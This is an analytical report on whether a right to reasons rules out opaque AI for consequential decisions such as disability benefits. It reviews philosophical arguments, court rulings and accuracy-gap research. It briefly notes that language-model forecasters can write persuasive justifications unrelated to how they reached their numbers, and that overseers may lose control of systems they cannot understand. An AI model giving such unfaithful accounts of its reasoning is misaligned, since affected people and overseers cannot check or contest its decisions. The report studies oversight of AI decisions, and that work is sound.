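# Does a right to reasons limit handing consequential decisions to AI that people cannot understand?

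## What a right to reasons is and how it could rule out a decision-maker

A right to reasons requires whoever makes a consequential decision about a person to give that person the considerations that justify it. The idea is older than computers, and several legal systems already require some version of it. It has drawn new attention because software that learns from data now helps to settle bail hearings, medical diagnoses and job applications, and often nobody can say why it produced its result. If people have a right to reasons, it might not only require decision-makers to explain their decisions better but also exclude some decision-makers altogether, including ones that make fewer mistakes than the people they replaced.

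Suppose a woman with a chronic back condition applies for a disability benefit. Officials used to decide such claims, but a machine-learning system now does. When senior assessors thoroughly reviewed a large sample of files, the system agreed with them more often than the officials did. The system refuses her claim. She asks why, and the agency cannot tell her, because neither its staff nor the engineers who built the system know.

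The agency could still write to her. One letter might give *reasons for the decision*, meaning considerations about her case that the agency offers to justify the outcome. For example, the agency might say that the benefit goes to people who cannot stand for twenty minutes, and that her physiotherapist reported in March that she can stand for an hour. She could then challenge the decision, perhaps by showing that the report predates a relapse or that the physiotherapist mixed up two patients.

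A different letter might give *reasons for the procedure*, which justify deciding cases of this kind in this way, whatever the outcome of any one case. The agency might write that the system makes fewer mistakes than the officials did and answers in a day. Both points may be true, but the agency could have sent the same letter to somebody whose claim succeeded, and nothing in it is about this claimant's back.

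Or the agency might offer a *causal explanation*, an account of what produced the output. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, borrows a test from the philosophy of causation: X causally explains Y if changing X, while holding the other causes fixed, is accompanied by a change in Y or in the probability of Y. Suppose the engineers discover that the system would have granted the claim if her form had come from another clinic. That explains the refusal but doesn't justify it, and if anything gives her grounds for an appeal.

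The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, also distinguishes intentional explanations, which cite the considerations that actually moved the person who decided. An official might refuse a claim out of dislike and then cite the physiotherapist. The reason in the letter would be a good one, but it would have played no part in the refusal.

### Why a decision-maker would owe reasons

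Defenders of the right appeal to several grounds. Reasons let people argue their own case. Giving reasons also shows respect, since it treats the applicant as someone who can weigh and answer them. And an agency that can withhold a person's income without explaining why seems to hold power over her that it has no right to. This last argument depends on wider theories of legitimacy, which concern whether power over someone is exercised rightfully, as distinct from whether the outcome is correct. Vaassen stresses the role of reasons in planning. In one of Vaassen's examples, a system called GOV-1 handles every application for a government job. It is the most reliable selector available, but it gives no explanations. Even if GOV-1 always picks the right candidate, the others cannot find out what to study or which experience to gain, so they lose some of their ability to shape their own lives.

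Vredenburgh has worked out the self-advocacy ground in most detail, using an interest-based account of rights. On this account, a right limits a decision-maker's discretion, and a proposed limit must pass three tests. It must protect a weighty and widespread interest against a standing threat, protect that interest better than the alternatives would, and impose a tolerable burden, meaning one that nobody affected could reasonably reject.

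The right protects an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which covers having a say in what the rules are, using them to guide one's conduct, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Vredenburgh thinks this interest is weighty in institutions that are hierarchical and that people cannot realistically avoid. A benefits agency is both. These features also threaten the interest, because powerful, complicated organisations tend to become opaque to the people under them, as they did long before they used software.

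Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need reasons, not just evidence that something has gone wrong. One employer after another turned down Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, after a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest band. This was evidence of possible discrimination, and his father, a retired lawyer, used it to file a complaint. But most people in Behm's position would not have known what the score meant or whether an employer could legitimately use it.

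The cost test limits what the right contains. Tailoring a full account of every decision to every person would be ruinously expensive, so Vredenburgh asks for less: a high-level description of the rules, the main reasons in their favour, general information about what people can do to meet them, and free access to experts, such as caseworkers, who can help. An Australian scheme shows how much general information can help. The government used an algorithm to look for welfare overpayments. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so many people with seasonal or irregular work were sent mistaken debt notices. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct the errors without knowing how the algorithm had handled their own file.

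The Australian example gives Vredenburgh less support when the decision-maker is like the one in the benefit case. The Australian flaw lay in a rule that fits into one sentence, whereas a system that has learned thousands of faint statistical associations may have no such rule to publicise. Vredenburgh grants that some processes will allow only very abstract and somewhat inaccurate explanations, and makes the response depend on the stakes. When the stakes are low, the right does not apply. When they are high, abstract explanations may be enough if the institution is handing out benefits, such as job offers. If it is handing out harms or entitlements, the right rules out opaque procedures that leave people no chance to understand how to conform to the rules.

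A disability benefit is presumably a high-stakes entitlement, so the refused applicant seems to fall under the prohibition. But her complaint is that she cannot tell whether the agency made a mistake, not that she cannot learn how to conform her conduct to the rules, since her eligibility depends on how bad her back is. The argument for excluding the system therefore has to rest mainly on her inability to check for mistakes.

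### What makes a system opaque, and when it decides

Vaassen distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where an institution hides how its system works or that it uses one, and disclosure is the remedy. Vredenburgh describes a proprietary model that the Washington, D.C. school system used in decisions to fire teachers, who could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. The second is a lack of training. An explanation is available but the person cannot follow it, and an adviser can help. The third, and the hardest to address, is complexity that even experts cannot understand. Publishing such a system's code or hiring a statistician for the person affected would not produce the missing reasons.

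Of the three obstacles, only the last, complexity, supports a ban, because less drastic measures can remove the other two. This report therefore calls a system *opaque* (or *inscrutable*) if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output even with full access to it. An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow the whole process, such as a score that adds up a few points for age, diagnosis and mobility.

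Vredenburgh uses the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing the high-level rules that link a system's inputs to its outputs, knowing how the code carries them out, and knowing what happened in one run. Engineers can sometimes provide the first kind of knowledge without the others by building a simpler model with explicit rules and checking whether it gives the same answers as the complex one on new cases. An agency could then make decisions with the complex system and explain them with the simple one. Vredenburgh acknowledges the worry that a simplified model can give people an illusion of understanding and leave more room for unfair decisions.

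Nobody can sensibly demand the complete mechanism behind a decision. Vaassen reports the objection that human deciders are opaque too: when a hiring committee says that a candidate's references were unconvincing, no one asks for the state of its members' neurons. The right can require of machines only what a conscientious human decision-maker could provide.

It also matters how much the system decides. Engineers and regulators speak of a human *in the loop* when no output takes effect until a person approves it, *on the loop* when outputs take effect unless a supervisor intervenes, and *out of the loop* when nobody reviews individual cases. These labels describe the formal arrangement, which can mislead. An official who must sign every refusal, but has ten minutes for each file and no grounds for disputing a system with a better record than hers, will sign nearly all of them. *Delegation*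 here means letting a system's output settle a decision, whether or not a human formally signs it, so an agency can delegate with a human in the loop. An official who reads the file, reaches her own view and uses the output as one more piece of evidence has not delegated the decision.

### When the machine is as good as the experts

The hard cases involve *superhuman judgment*, meaning judgment in some domain that is reliably better than that of the best human experts. If opaque systems were worse at the job, the problem would not be very pressing, since an agency would have no good reason to want them. Chess and Go programs reached superhuman level years ago, but games have fixed rules and a clear winner. Forecasting world events is a better test, partly because nobody yet knows the answers to the questions the system is asked, as *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford,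 2026) points out.

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. The summer gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero, because chance alone would produce one at least that large about 94 times in 100 if the teams were equally good. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

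A second test, ForecastBench, gives a similar result. A perfect forecaster would score 100 on it, and one who always answers "50-50" would score 50. Harford gives 68.9 for the typical "superforecaster" (a person with a proven record of accurate predictions) and 68.8 for the best specialised AI. The people answered their questions in 2024 and the machines are answering different ones now, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Alexander (2026) goes a little further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, saying that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. Experts whom Alexander interviewed still rank AI below the best superforecasters on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if some policy or event occurred.

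Parity is not yet superhuman judgment, but a 20-point gap closed in about a year, and an agency choosing a system today also has to think about the next one. The comparison with benefits is limited, though, because we can check a forecast against what happens, but no later event shows whether the woman with the bad back was entitled to her money. Somebody has to judge the system's accuracy against careful human assessments, which makes it much harder to show that the system is better than the assessors.

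A fluent explanation does not show whether a system has given its reasons. Modern forecasting bots run on language models, which can write a persuasive paragraph in support of almost any number, and that paragraph may have nothing to do with how the bot produced the number. Harford remarks that experts and language models are both good at plausible self-justification.

### The argument

The case for excluding some systems from some decisions can now be put in five premises.

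1. Decision-makers owe people reasons for consequential decisions about them.
2. The reasons must be ones that bore on the decision and that the person can understand.
3. Some AI systems cannot supply such reasons.
4. Nothing else discharges the duty.
5. Nothing outweighs the duty, and the person has not waived it.

Therefore those systems may not make those decisions.

The conclusion is narrower than a ban on opaque AI, because an agency could still use such a system to find files that deserve a second look, as long as an official then really decides. The conclusion also does not depend on the system being biased or unreliable, so a better track record does not directly rebut it.

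To defeat the first premise, a critic would have to show that a consequential decision can be rightful when nobody gives reasons for it, as people seem to accept when a jury returns a verdict without explanation, and that refusing someone a benefit is relevantly similar. To defeat the second, a critic would need only to show that a sound justification serves the applicant just as well when it played no part in the decision, or when only her adviser can understand it. Vredenburgh's account partly supports this second objection, because it allows approximate rules to explain what a more complex process decided.

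The third premise is false if engineers can extract reasons from these systems that are both faithful to the decision and simple enough to follow. The *accuracy gap* is the difference in error rate between the best opaque system and the best interpretable one for the same task. If this gap is close to zero, accepting the conclusion would sacrifice little accuracy, even if the third premise is true.

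Defeating the fourth means showing that something else gives the applicant what reasons would have given her. Possible substitutes include good reasons for the procedure, regular audits, and an appeal to a person who decides the case afresh. Vaassen considers adding a second decision-maker to check the first, and concludes that people would still not know how to affect the outcome.

A critic could challenge the fifth premise in two ways. One is to show that the people whom a more accurate system would spare from wrongful refusal have a stronger complaint than those whom it would refuse without reasons. The other is to show that the applicant freely gave up her claim to reasons, knowing what she was giving up and having a real alternative.

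## From a duty to explain to a ban on systems that cannot be explained

People who agree that an agency owes reasons for its decisions can still disagree about what follows when its best system cannot supply any. They might draw any of four conclusions, each more restrictive than the one before:

1. *Explain what you can.* The agency may use any system it likes, but must pass on whatever explanation it can get.
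2. *Prefer interpretable models.* The agency must choose a system that people can follow if one does the job nearly as well.
3. *No opaque verdicts.* The agency may never let the output of an opaque system settle a consequential decision.
4. *Closed domains.* Some decisions belong to people, and no AI system may make them, however well anyone can explain it.

The duty to give reasons is almost enough on its own to require an agency to explain what it can. It supports a preference for interpretable models only if it governs which tools the agency chooses as well as how it uses the tools it has. That preference also depends on how many extra mistakes fuller reasons would justify.

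Whether a duty to explain justifies a ban on opaque verdicts depends on what kind of duty it is. A doctor who forgets to return a patient's call has failed in a duty but may keep practicing. A trustee, however, must account to the beneficiaries for their money, and someone who cannot keep accounts should not become a trustee. The ban follows if giving reasons is like keeping a trustee's accounts and nothing else can substitute for reasons.

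Closing a domain to automated decisions would exclude a ten-line points score as well as the most complicated neural network, so it requires a premise unrelated to opacity. The usual premise is that a human being must answer for the decision.

### The same impossibility, opposite inferences

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues that organisations should be legally required to show that they can explain and justify any automated decision that affects people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities, and should not be allowed to automate the decision if they cannot. Maclure derives this from "public reason", John Rawls's idea that those who exercise political power must justify it in terms that citizens with different moral and religious views could accept. Maclure rejects the objection that human brains are opaque too, because it compares isolated minds with machines and ignores the institutions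 in which people reason. A benefits officer, for example, has to record her reasons, and colleagues and tribunals can dispute them. The obligation falls on the organisation, which might meet it through its procedures instead of better engineering.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, starts from much the same facts but casts doubt on the right. Suppose a bank tells someone that it refused her a mortgage because of her short loan history. To judge whether the refusal was fair, she also needs to know whether the bank counts loan history because it shows how people handle credit or because it goes along with being rich. An explanation worth having must therefore often give a reason, not just a factor that affected the result. But engineers may be unable to identify even the factors in a complex system, and Taylor thinks it may make no sense to ask such a system for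 reasons, any more than it would to ask a cloud why it rained. If nobody can supply these explanations, there may be no right to them.

Maclure and Taylor could both accept that if people have a right to reasons, systems that give none should not be allowed to make decisions. Maclure affirms the right and so rejects the systems, while Taylor thinks the systems cannot meet the demand for reasons and concludes that the right is hard to defend.

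Taylor's inference is sound when the person who owes the duty has no way of meeting it. Nobody has a right to be told next year's rainfall, for example. But the benefits agency could have kept its officials. It is unable to give reasons only because it uses this system, and people do not normally escape a duty by choosing a method that prevents them from performing it. A debtor who gives away his savings still owes the money. The comparison with the cloud also seems mistaken, because the claimant is asking the agency for reasons, not the system. Taylor's argument is stronger for jobs that no explainable decision-maker could do, such as screening millions of card payments for fraud as they happen.

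Taylor also objects that a serious right to explanation would burden banks, hospitals and police forces with far more scrutiny than actuaries and bank managers ever faced. That is a reason to keep the right narrow, as Vredenburgh's cost test does, but it doesn't show that the right is empty.

Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead of relying on explanations. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to condemn it, however it works. This approach would detect many injustices to groups, but it would do less for the woman with the bad back, because a system with an excellent overall record might still have refused her by mistake. Taylor leaves open how well attention to outcomes can serve individual interests such as autonomy.

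### Explaining the decision instead of the system

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, looks for a position between these two. On this view, the final decision needs an explanation, but an agency may use an opaque system for an earlier stage or a different question if a person can then justify the outcome without mentioning the system. The agency should avoid systems whose output has the same content as the decision, such as "refuse this claim", because the person in charge then has little to do except agree or disagree.

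Buijsman gives three examples. One research team designed a system to help doctors diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system suggests hypotheses and recommends the tests that would most reduce the uncertainty, but it does not give a diagnosis. The doctor decides from test results that she knows how to read. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, one radiologist and one AI system independently examined each mammogram, replacing the usual two radiologists, and the woman had further tests if either flagged the mammogram. This arrangement found more cancers with less work. In the last example, a health insurer lets a system pay claims that score above a threshold. An employee decides the rest without any help from AI, told only that they are complicated, and pays many of them.

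The insurer's arrangement would suit the benefits agency well. The system could grant the clear cases at once, since people whose claims succeed rarely need to contest the decision. Officials could decide the others from the file. The woman with the bad back might still lose, but an official could tell her why.

This approach would work less well for scarce goods. Everyone who qualifies can receive a disability benefit, but giving a job or a kidney to one person means denying it to another, so an automatic acceptance also leaves someone else rejected without an explanation. In the screening example, if only the system flagged a woman's scan, nobody can tell her why, although she now faces an anxious wait and perhaps a biopsy. Buijsman accepts that false alarms can be very harmful, but relies on the fact that people still make the final diagnosis. The doctor treating suspected sepsis can explain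 her conclusion from the tests she ran, but she may be unable to explain why the system never suggested other tests.

Buijsman does not make the proposal an absolute ban. If an opaque system led to better decisions even after allowing for all the ways people misuse its output, its outcomes would give no reason to object to it, but the procedural objections would remain. The lack of an explanation is therefore a strong but not automatically decisive reason to redesign the process.

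### The official who merely signs

This proposal depends on the human really deciding. Suppose the official who has ten minutes for each file must now give her own reasons. The system recommends refusal. She searches the file for support, finds the physiotherapist's report and cites it in a clear letter that never mentions the system. She has met Buijsman's requirement on a loose reading.

But if the system had recommended a grant, she might have found a note about the claimant's relapse and cited that instead. The causal test from Vaassen's work reveals this problem by checking whether the decision changes when the output changes but the file stays the same. If it does, the output determined the decision, and the agency has delegated it to the system, whatever reasons the letter gives.

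So besides being able to write a justification, the official has to form her view before seeing the output, or without seeing it at all, as the insurer's employee does. In experiments, many people working with AI follow bad recommendations and ignore good ones, which supports this precaution.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns the decisions that AI developers reserve for human approval, suggests detecting rubber-stamping by mixing deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and measuring how many of the flawed ones the approvers override. A benefits agency could do the same by deliberately marking some valid claims for refusal. It would also need to count overrides of sound recommendations, because an official who overrode every recommendation would otherwise get a perfect score.

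Better systems make the problem harder. Suppose the system is wrong in 2 files out of 100 and the official in 10, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in about 12 files, and she will be wrong in about 10 of those. A manager who cared only about accuracy would tell her to stop disagreeing. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, call this the accountability-capability paradox, in which a system becomes harder for its overseers to second-guess as it improves, and the pressure to defer grows.

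They illustrate nominal oversight with the Australian welfare-debt scheme known as Robodebt. The government gradually removed human review of the notices, hundreds of thousands of debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. The scheme ran on a crude averaging rule, so it seems that officials may stop checking even a system that is not especially capable.

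### Substitutes for individual reasons

Perhaps the agency could give the claimant something other than the reasons that produced the decision. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that a right to justification matters to people, not a right to explanation. They think software for explaining opaque models neither reveals what produced a decision, as it is supposed to, nor provides a good justification. For example, a popular tool called LIME fits a simple formula that gives the same answer as the model for one rejected loan applicant. But a simple formula that matches a complex model in one case will not match it in all the others, so the next applicant gets a different formula.

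Babic and colleagues propose instead that a person justify the decision with a moral argument. Suppose Tom wants to know why a system has put him low in the queue for a kidney. An adequate answer might compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and the years he could expect to gain with those of other patients, and would give no weight to his race. Babic and colleagues compare this to the work of an appeal court, which asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not investigate what actually led the judge to the decision. They think people may have a claim to a justification for the most sensitive decisions, and could apply for one in less serious cases.

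How much this gives Tom depends on what happens when the hospital cannot find a good justification. If the staff must then change the ranking, they have to work out for themselves roughly where he belongs, and the system no longer decides his place. If they only look for reasons to support the ranking, Tom is in the same position as the claimant whose official went looking for the physiotherapist's report. If several rankings are defensible and the system picks one, Tom would learn why his place is acceptable but not why he isn't ten places higher. That may be tolerable in a queue, but a disability claimant either meets the threshold or does not, so she needs to know why refusal is correct, not just why it is defensible.

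The comparison with judges also leaves out how giving reasons affects later decisions. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that human and machine decision-making are not equally opaque, because people tend to act in line with the reasons they have given. A judge who excuses one late filing because of illness is under pressure to excuse the next one caused by illness. Nothing makes the ranking system conform to the justification the hospital wrote for Tom.

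In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that governments should justify whole systems to the public. They would defend the measure a system optimises, how well its developers trained it to do so, and how it distributes benefits and burdens across society. Pamuk is wary of explanations that tell individuals what to change. If a child-protection system told parents that they could keep their child by moving house, they would have little choice but to obey and no way to tell whether the advice made sense. The explanation would help them keep their child, but it would also increase the state's power over them.

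These public justifications give voters something to dispute and someone to hold responsible. But they justify the procedure, and Buijsman points out that a system that is acceptable as a whole can still make mistakes in single cases. The agency can therefore owe the claimant an explanation of why it refused her claim, in addition to the account of its system that it owes the public.

Having a person review a refusal on appeal comes closest to meeting the duty to explain, because the reviewer can either find a real reason for the refusal or reverse it. But this helps only claimants who appeal, and those who are ill or assume that the computer must be right may never do so. Those who do appeal have to argue against a decision without knowing its grounds, and they may have to live without the money in the meantime. The insurer's arrangement avoids these problems by having a person decide before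 a claim is refused.

### Closing whole domains

Engin and colleagues go further and describe a "non-delegable core" of government decisions that no algorithm may make. These are decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgment about circumstances nobody could fully specify in advance. For these decisions, a human must be present in the act of deciding, and supervising from a distance or reviewing the output afterwards is not enough.

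In the 1970s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues argue, without relying on any such weakness, that legitimate authority must run in an unbroken chain from the public to somebody whom others can sanction or remove, and that a machine cannot bear responsibility. They say that having people write the system's rules does not solve this problem, because core decisions are the ones that rules written in advance fail to cover. Having a second AI system check the first does not solve it either, since that lengthens the chain without ending it in a person. They concede that a well-designed system can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest, but say this improves the outputs without changing who answers for them.

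They also apply the idea to patterns of decisions. Removing one post from a social network rarely matters much, but millions of removals can narrow public debate. For such patterns, they ask for an institution that continuously monitors the pattern and can correct it, rather than a person involved in every decision.

The criteria are broad, since meeting any one of them is sufficient. Parking fines and tax assessments, for example, are both exercises of coercive power. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundaries in areas such as welfare and immigration to later work. They also describe an older system in which a minister answered to parliament for every decision made under the minister's authority, including thousands that the minister never saw. If a minister can answer for an unknown official's decision, it is not obvious why the same minister could not answer for a machine's. They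 could reply that the official at least applied the principle to the case, but then their argument depends on the official's judgment as well as the chain of responsibility.

The proposal is also less closely tied to the right to reasons than it first appears. It would exclude a points score that the claimant could check by hand, and a human decider might still not explain her decision.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) gives an argument closer to the worry about opacity. Democracies already hand power to central banks and constitutional courts, but they can monitor those bodies, assess their performance and revoke the delegation. If an AI system understood its overseers far better than they understood it, they would begin to lose that control. The argument seems strongest where results are hard to check. A government doesn't need to know how a system works to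 notice that it forecasts inflation badly and stop using it, but it would have more trouble noticing that a system wrongly refused one deserving claimant in fifty.

### What courts and legislatures have done

At least one court has explicitly derived a prohibition from a duty to explain. In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let public authorities make individual decisions by algorithm alone. The Council upheld the law because of its safeguards. The authority must say that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe the algorithm's main features. Anyone affected can appeal, and the authority may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. An algorithm that processes sensitive data, which include health data, may not be the sole basis of a decision, so a French agency could not refuse a disability claim by algorithm alone.

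The Council added that the authority must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it handled her case. It therefore concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. This is narrower than a ban on opaque decisions. A neural network that engineers train once and then freeze does not revise its rules in use, so the exclusion does not expressly cover it, although the authority would still have to give the detailed explanation. And because the exclusion applies only when an algorithm is the sole basis of a decision, an official's signature might be enough to avoid it.

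In March 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set a stricter standard for elections. Some districts had used voting computers in the 2005 federal election, and these stored the votes only in electronic memory. The court held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without special technical knowledge, and that expert testing and official approval of the machines could not replace that check. It objected to the machines even though it found no evidence that they had miscounted, and it let the election result stand.

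The German judgment goes further than the argument about opaque AI in one respect, because it rejected voting machines that specialists could have understood. But it protects the public's ability to verify a procedure rather than an individual's right to reasons, and paper ballots were an easy alternative. The court also left room for machines that let voters check the record, such as with a paper printout.

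Most law requires explanations without forbidding opaque systems. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she could require an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. The ruling specifies what companies must explain but does not outlaw any type of model.

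The General Data Protection Regulation, the law at issue in that case, also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions that include explicit consent. The restriction applies to both simple and opaque systems. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the court made it harder to avoid the restriction by having a person sign off, holding that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

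Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions and of the main elements of those decisions. An agency could satisfy much of this as Buijsman recommends, by explaining the decision without explaining the system's internal workings. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the article applies from 2 August 2026, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems. Colorado's SB 26-189 also requires explanations without banning opaque systems.

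American credit law shows how a duty to give reasons can turn into a ban. Since the 1970s, lenders have had to tell rejected applicants the specific reasons for the refusal, and those reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered. The legislation does not mention opaque models, but in 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised lenders that they could not use an algorithm so complex that they were unable to state accurate reasons. How many models this excludes depends on what regulators accept as accurate. A lender could generate reasons with a tool such as LIME, which approximates how a model reached a particular decision. If regulators accepted that approximation, lenders could use even the most opaque models.

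## How much accuracy is lost by using interpretable models

If regulators reject approximate explanations, a lender has to use a model whose actual reasons it can state. How serious a drawback this is depends on how much less accurate such models are than ones people cannot understand.

The gap has a simple formal definition. Let *L(f)* be the error rate that a model *f* would have on new cases. Let *F* be all the models that engineers could build for the task, and let *S* be the ones among them that a person can follow from input to output. Then:

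accuracy gap = (lowest *L(f)* in *S*) − (lowest *L(f)* in *F*)

Every model in *S* also belongs to *F*, so the gap cannot be negative. An interpretable model can still beat an opaque one in practice, because engineers have limited data and may not find the best model of either kind. The gap also depends on how strictly one defines *S*, and will usually be larger if *S* includes only scores with five items than if it includes decision trees with fifty branches.

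### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

Many textbooks and reviews, such as *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), describe a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The statistician Leo Breiman called this trade-off the "Occam dilemma" in 2001. But he also noticed that for many datasets, very different models have about the same error. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

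*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives a precise version of this effect. For a chosen tolerance *θ*, such as one percentage point, the *Rashomon set* contains every model in *F* whose error on the available data is at most *θ* above the lowest error of any model in *F* on those data. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of models in *F* that belong to this set.

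When the ratio is large, the set probably includes a simple model. Suppose *F* contains 100,000 models, 1,000 of them are in the Rashomon set (a ratio of 1%), and the simple models are scattered through *F* at random. If there are 526 simple models, the chance that none of them is in the set is about 1 in 200. With a ratio of 5%, it would take 104 simple models to get the same chance, and with 0.1% it would take 5,156.

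Actual simple models are not a random sample, so Semenova and colleagues also give a result that relies on different assumptions. It assumes that a small change in a model changes its error only slightly, and that every complex model has a simple one close to it, as a wiggly curve often has a smoother curve nearby. The second assumption is more worrying, since for some tasks no simple model comes close. Engineers also cannot measure the set that matters, because it depends on future cases. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends a rough test that involves comparing several unrelated methods on the data. If they all perform about equally well, a search for a simple model is probably worthwhile.

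In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that large Rashomon sets come from noise. A problem is noisy if two people with identical records can have different outcomes. For example, one of two nineteen-year-olds with the same criminal record may reoffend while the other does not, and no model that sees only their records can tell them apart. Extra complexity then mostly fits chance patterns in the data, so many models end up about equally accurate. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks do far better on problems with little noise, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph. These include most work with images and language.

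The disability claim may be more like the photograph. If senior assessors who read the whole file nearly always agree about whether a claimant qualifies, the answer can be determined from the file with little noise. Predicting whether she will be back at work in a year would be much noisier. Rudin's argument therefore supports interpretable models more strongly for forecasts about people than for judgments about facts already in a file.

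The Rashomon effect also complicates the right to reasons. Two equally accurate scores may lead an agency to refuse different people, or to refuse the same person on different grounds. The agency could truthfully tell a claimant why the score it used led to her refusal, but she could reasonably ask why the agency chose that score over the other.

### The case for interpretable models before 2025

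Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for simple models in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Rudin argued that when the stakes are high, people should choose a model they can read instead of trying to explain an opaque one. The article compared COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, with a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years only if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On records from Broward County in Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS.

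The company behind COMPAS keeps its formula secret, and the formula may not be very complicated. The comparison therefore shows that three rules can match a widely sold product, but that product may be much less accurate than the best opaque model. The rules also show that an interpretable model does not necessarily provide reasons. A nineteen-year-old who asks why a judge kept him in jail would learn that he is young and male, which accurately explains what caused the decision but hardly justifies it.

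Rudin reached this view partly through a project that began in 2007 to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes. The data included repair tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records going back to the 1880s. More complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors to estimate a probability. But the power company's engineers could understand the regression, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data and so make the predictions more accurate.

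Some readable models have also done at least as well as opaque ones in credit scoring. In 2001 Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, reported that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connections on the same data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes a small decision tree that was right 72.3% of the time on a later dataset from the same company, matching the opaque models. The organisers of the competition that released the data had thought no such model existed.

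In the Fragile Families challenge, whose results the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, 160 teams used many different methods to predict six outcomes for children at age fifteen, including school grades and eviction. The teams had thousands of facts about some 4,000 American families, collected from each child's birth to age nine. Even the best entries predicted the outcomes poorly, and they barely beat a regression that used four variables. When every model is this poor, an agency loses little accuracy by choosing an interpretable one, but it also has little reason to let any of them decide.

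### Results for tabular data in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent evidence concerns tabular data, which has a row for each case and a column for each fact. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) publicly ranks methods on 51 datasets, selected from 1,053 because they represent real prediction tasks. In June 2025 the strongest methods included gradient-boosted trees, an opaque kind of model that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Tabular foundation models, which are also opaque, did best on smaller datasets. These are neural networks that have already learned from many other tables and need only a set of solved examples to start predicting on a new one.

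By October 2026 the foundation models had moved well ahead. *TabAbax* (2026) reports a rating of 1,781 for TabFM, one of the leaders, and 1,411 for a carefully tuned version of the boosted-tree method LightGBM. The ratings work as they do in chess, so TabFM should win on about 89% of datasets. But a win may be narrow. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains a second measure, "improvability", which is the percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is lower than a given method's, averaged over all datasets. It was 17% for LightGBM and 7% for TabFM. Replacing LightGBM with the best method for each dataset would cut a typical error of 0.10 to about 0.083.

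These figures compare opaque models with each other, but they matter for the accuracy gap because the best opaque model sets the standard. An interpretable model that matched boosted trees in 2019 may now be behind. In July 2025 Rudin wrote that very complex neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems. The newer rankings make this claim harder to defend but don't refute it. *TabAbax* acknowledges that its model may do worse on noisy tasks with weak patterns, because its developers filtered such tasks out of the training data, and many real datasets are like this.

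Direct comparisons show that the accuracy lost depends on the task and on what counts as interpretable. *XNNTab* (December 2025) tested several models on seven datasets, three of which appear below under the paper's abbreviations. The scores range from 0 to 1 and account for both missed cases and false alarms.

| Dataset | Best opaque model | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
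| CR | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 |

On the first dataset, a traditional regression performs nearly as well as any other model. On the second, the gap is 0.19 if the best interpretable model is the decision tree, but almost zero if XNNTab counts as interpretable. XNNTab is a neural network that its designers built to be readable, but a benefits claimant might not find it understandable.

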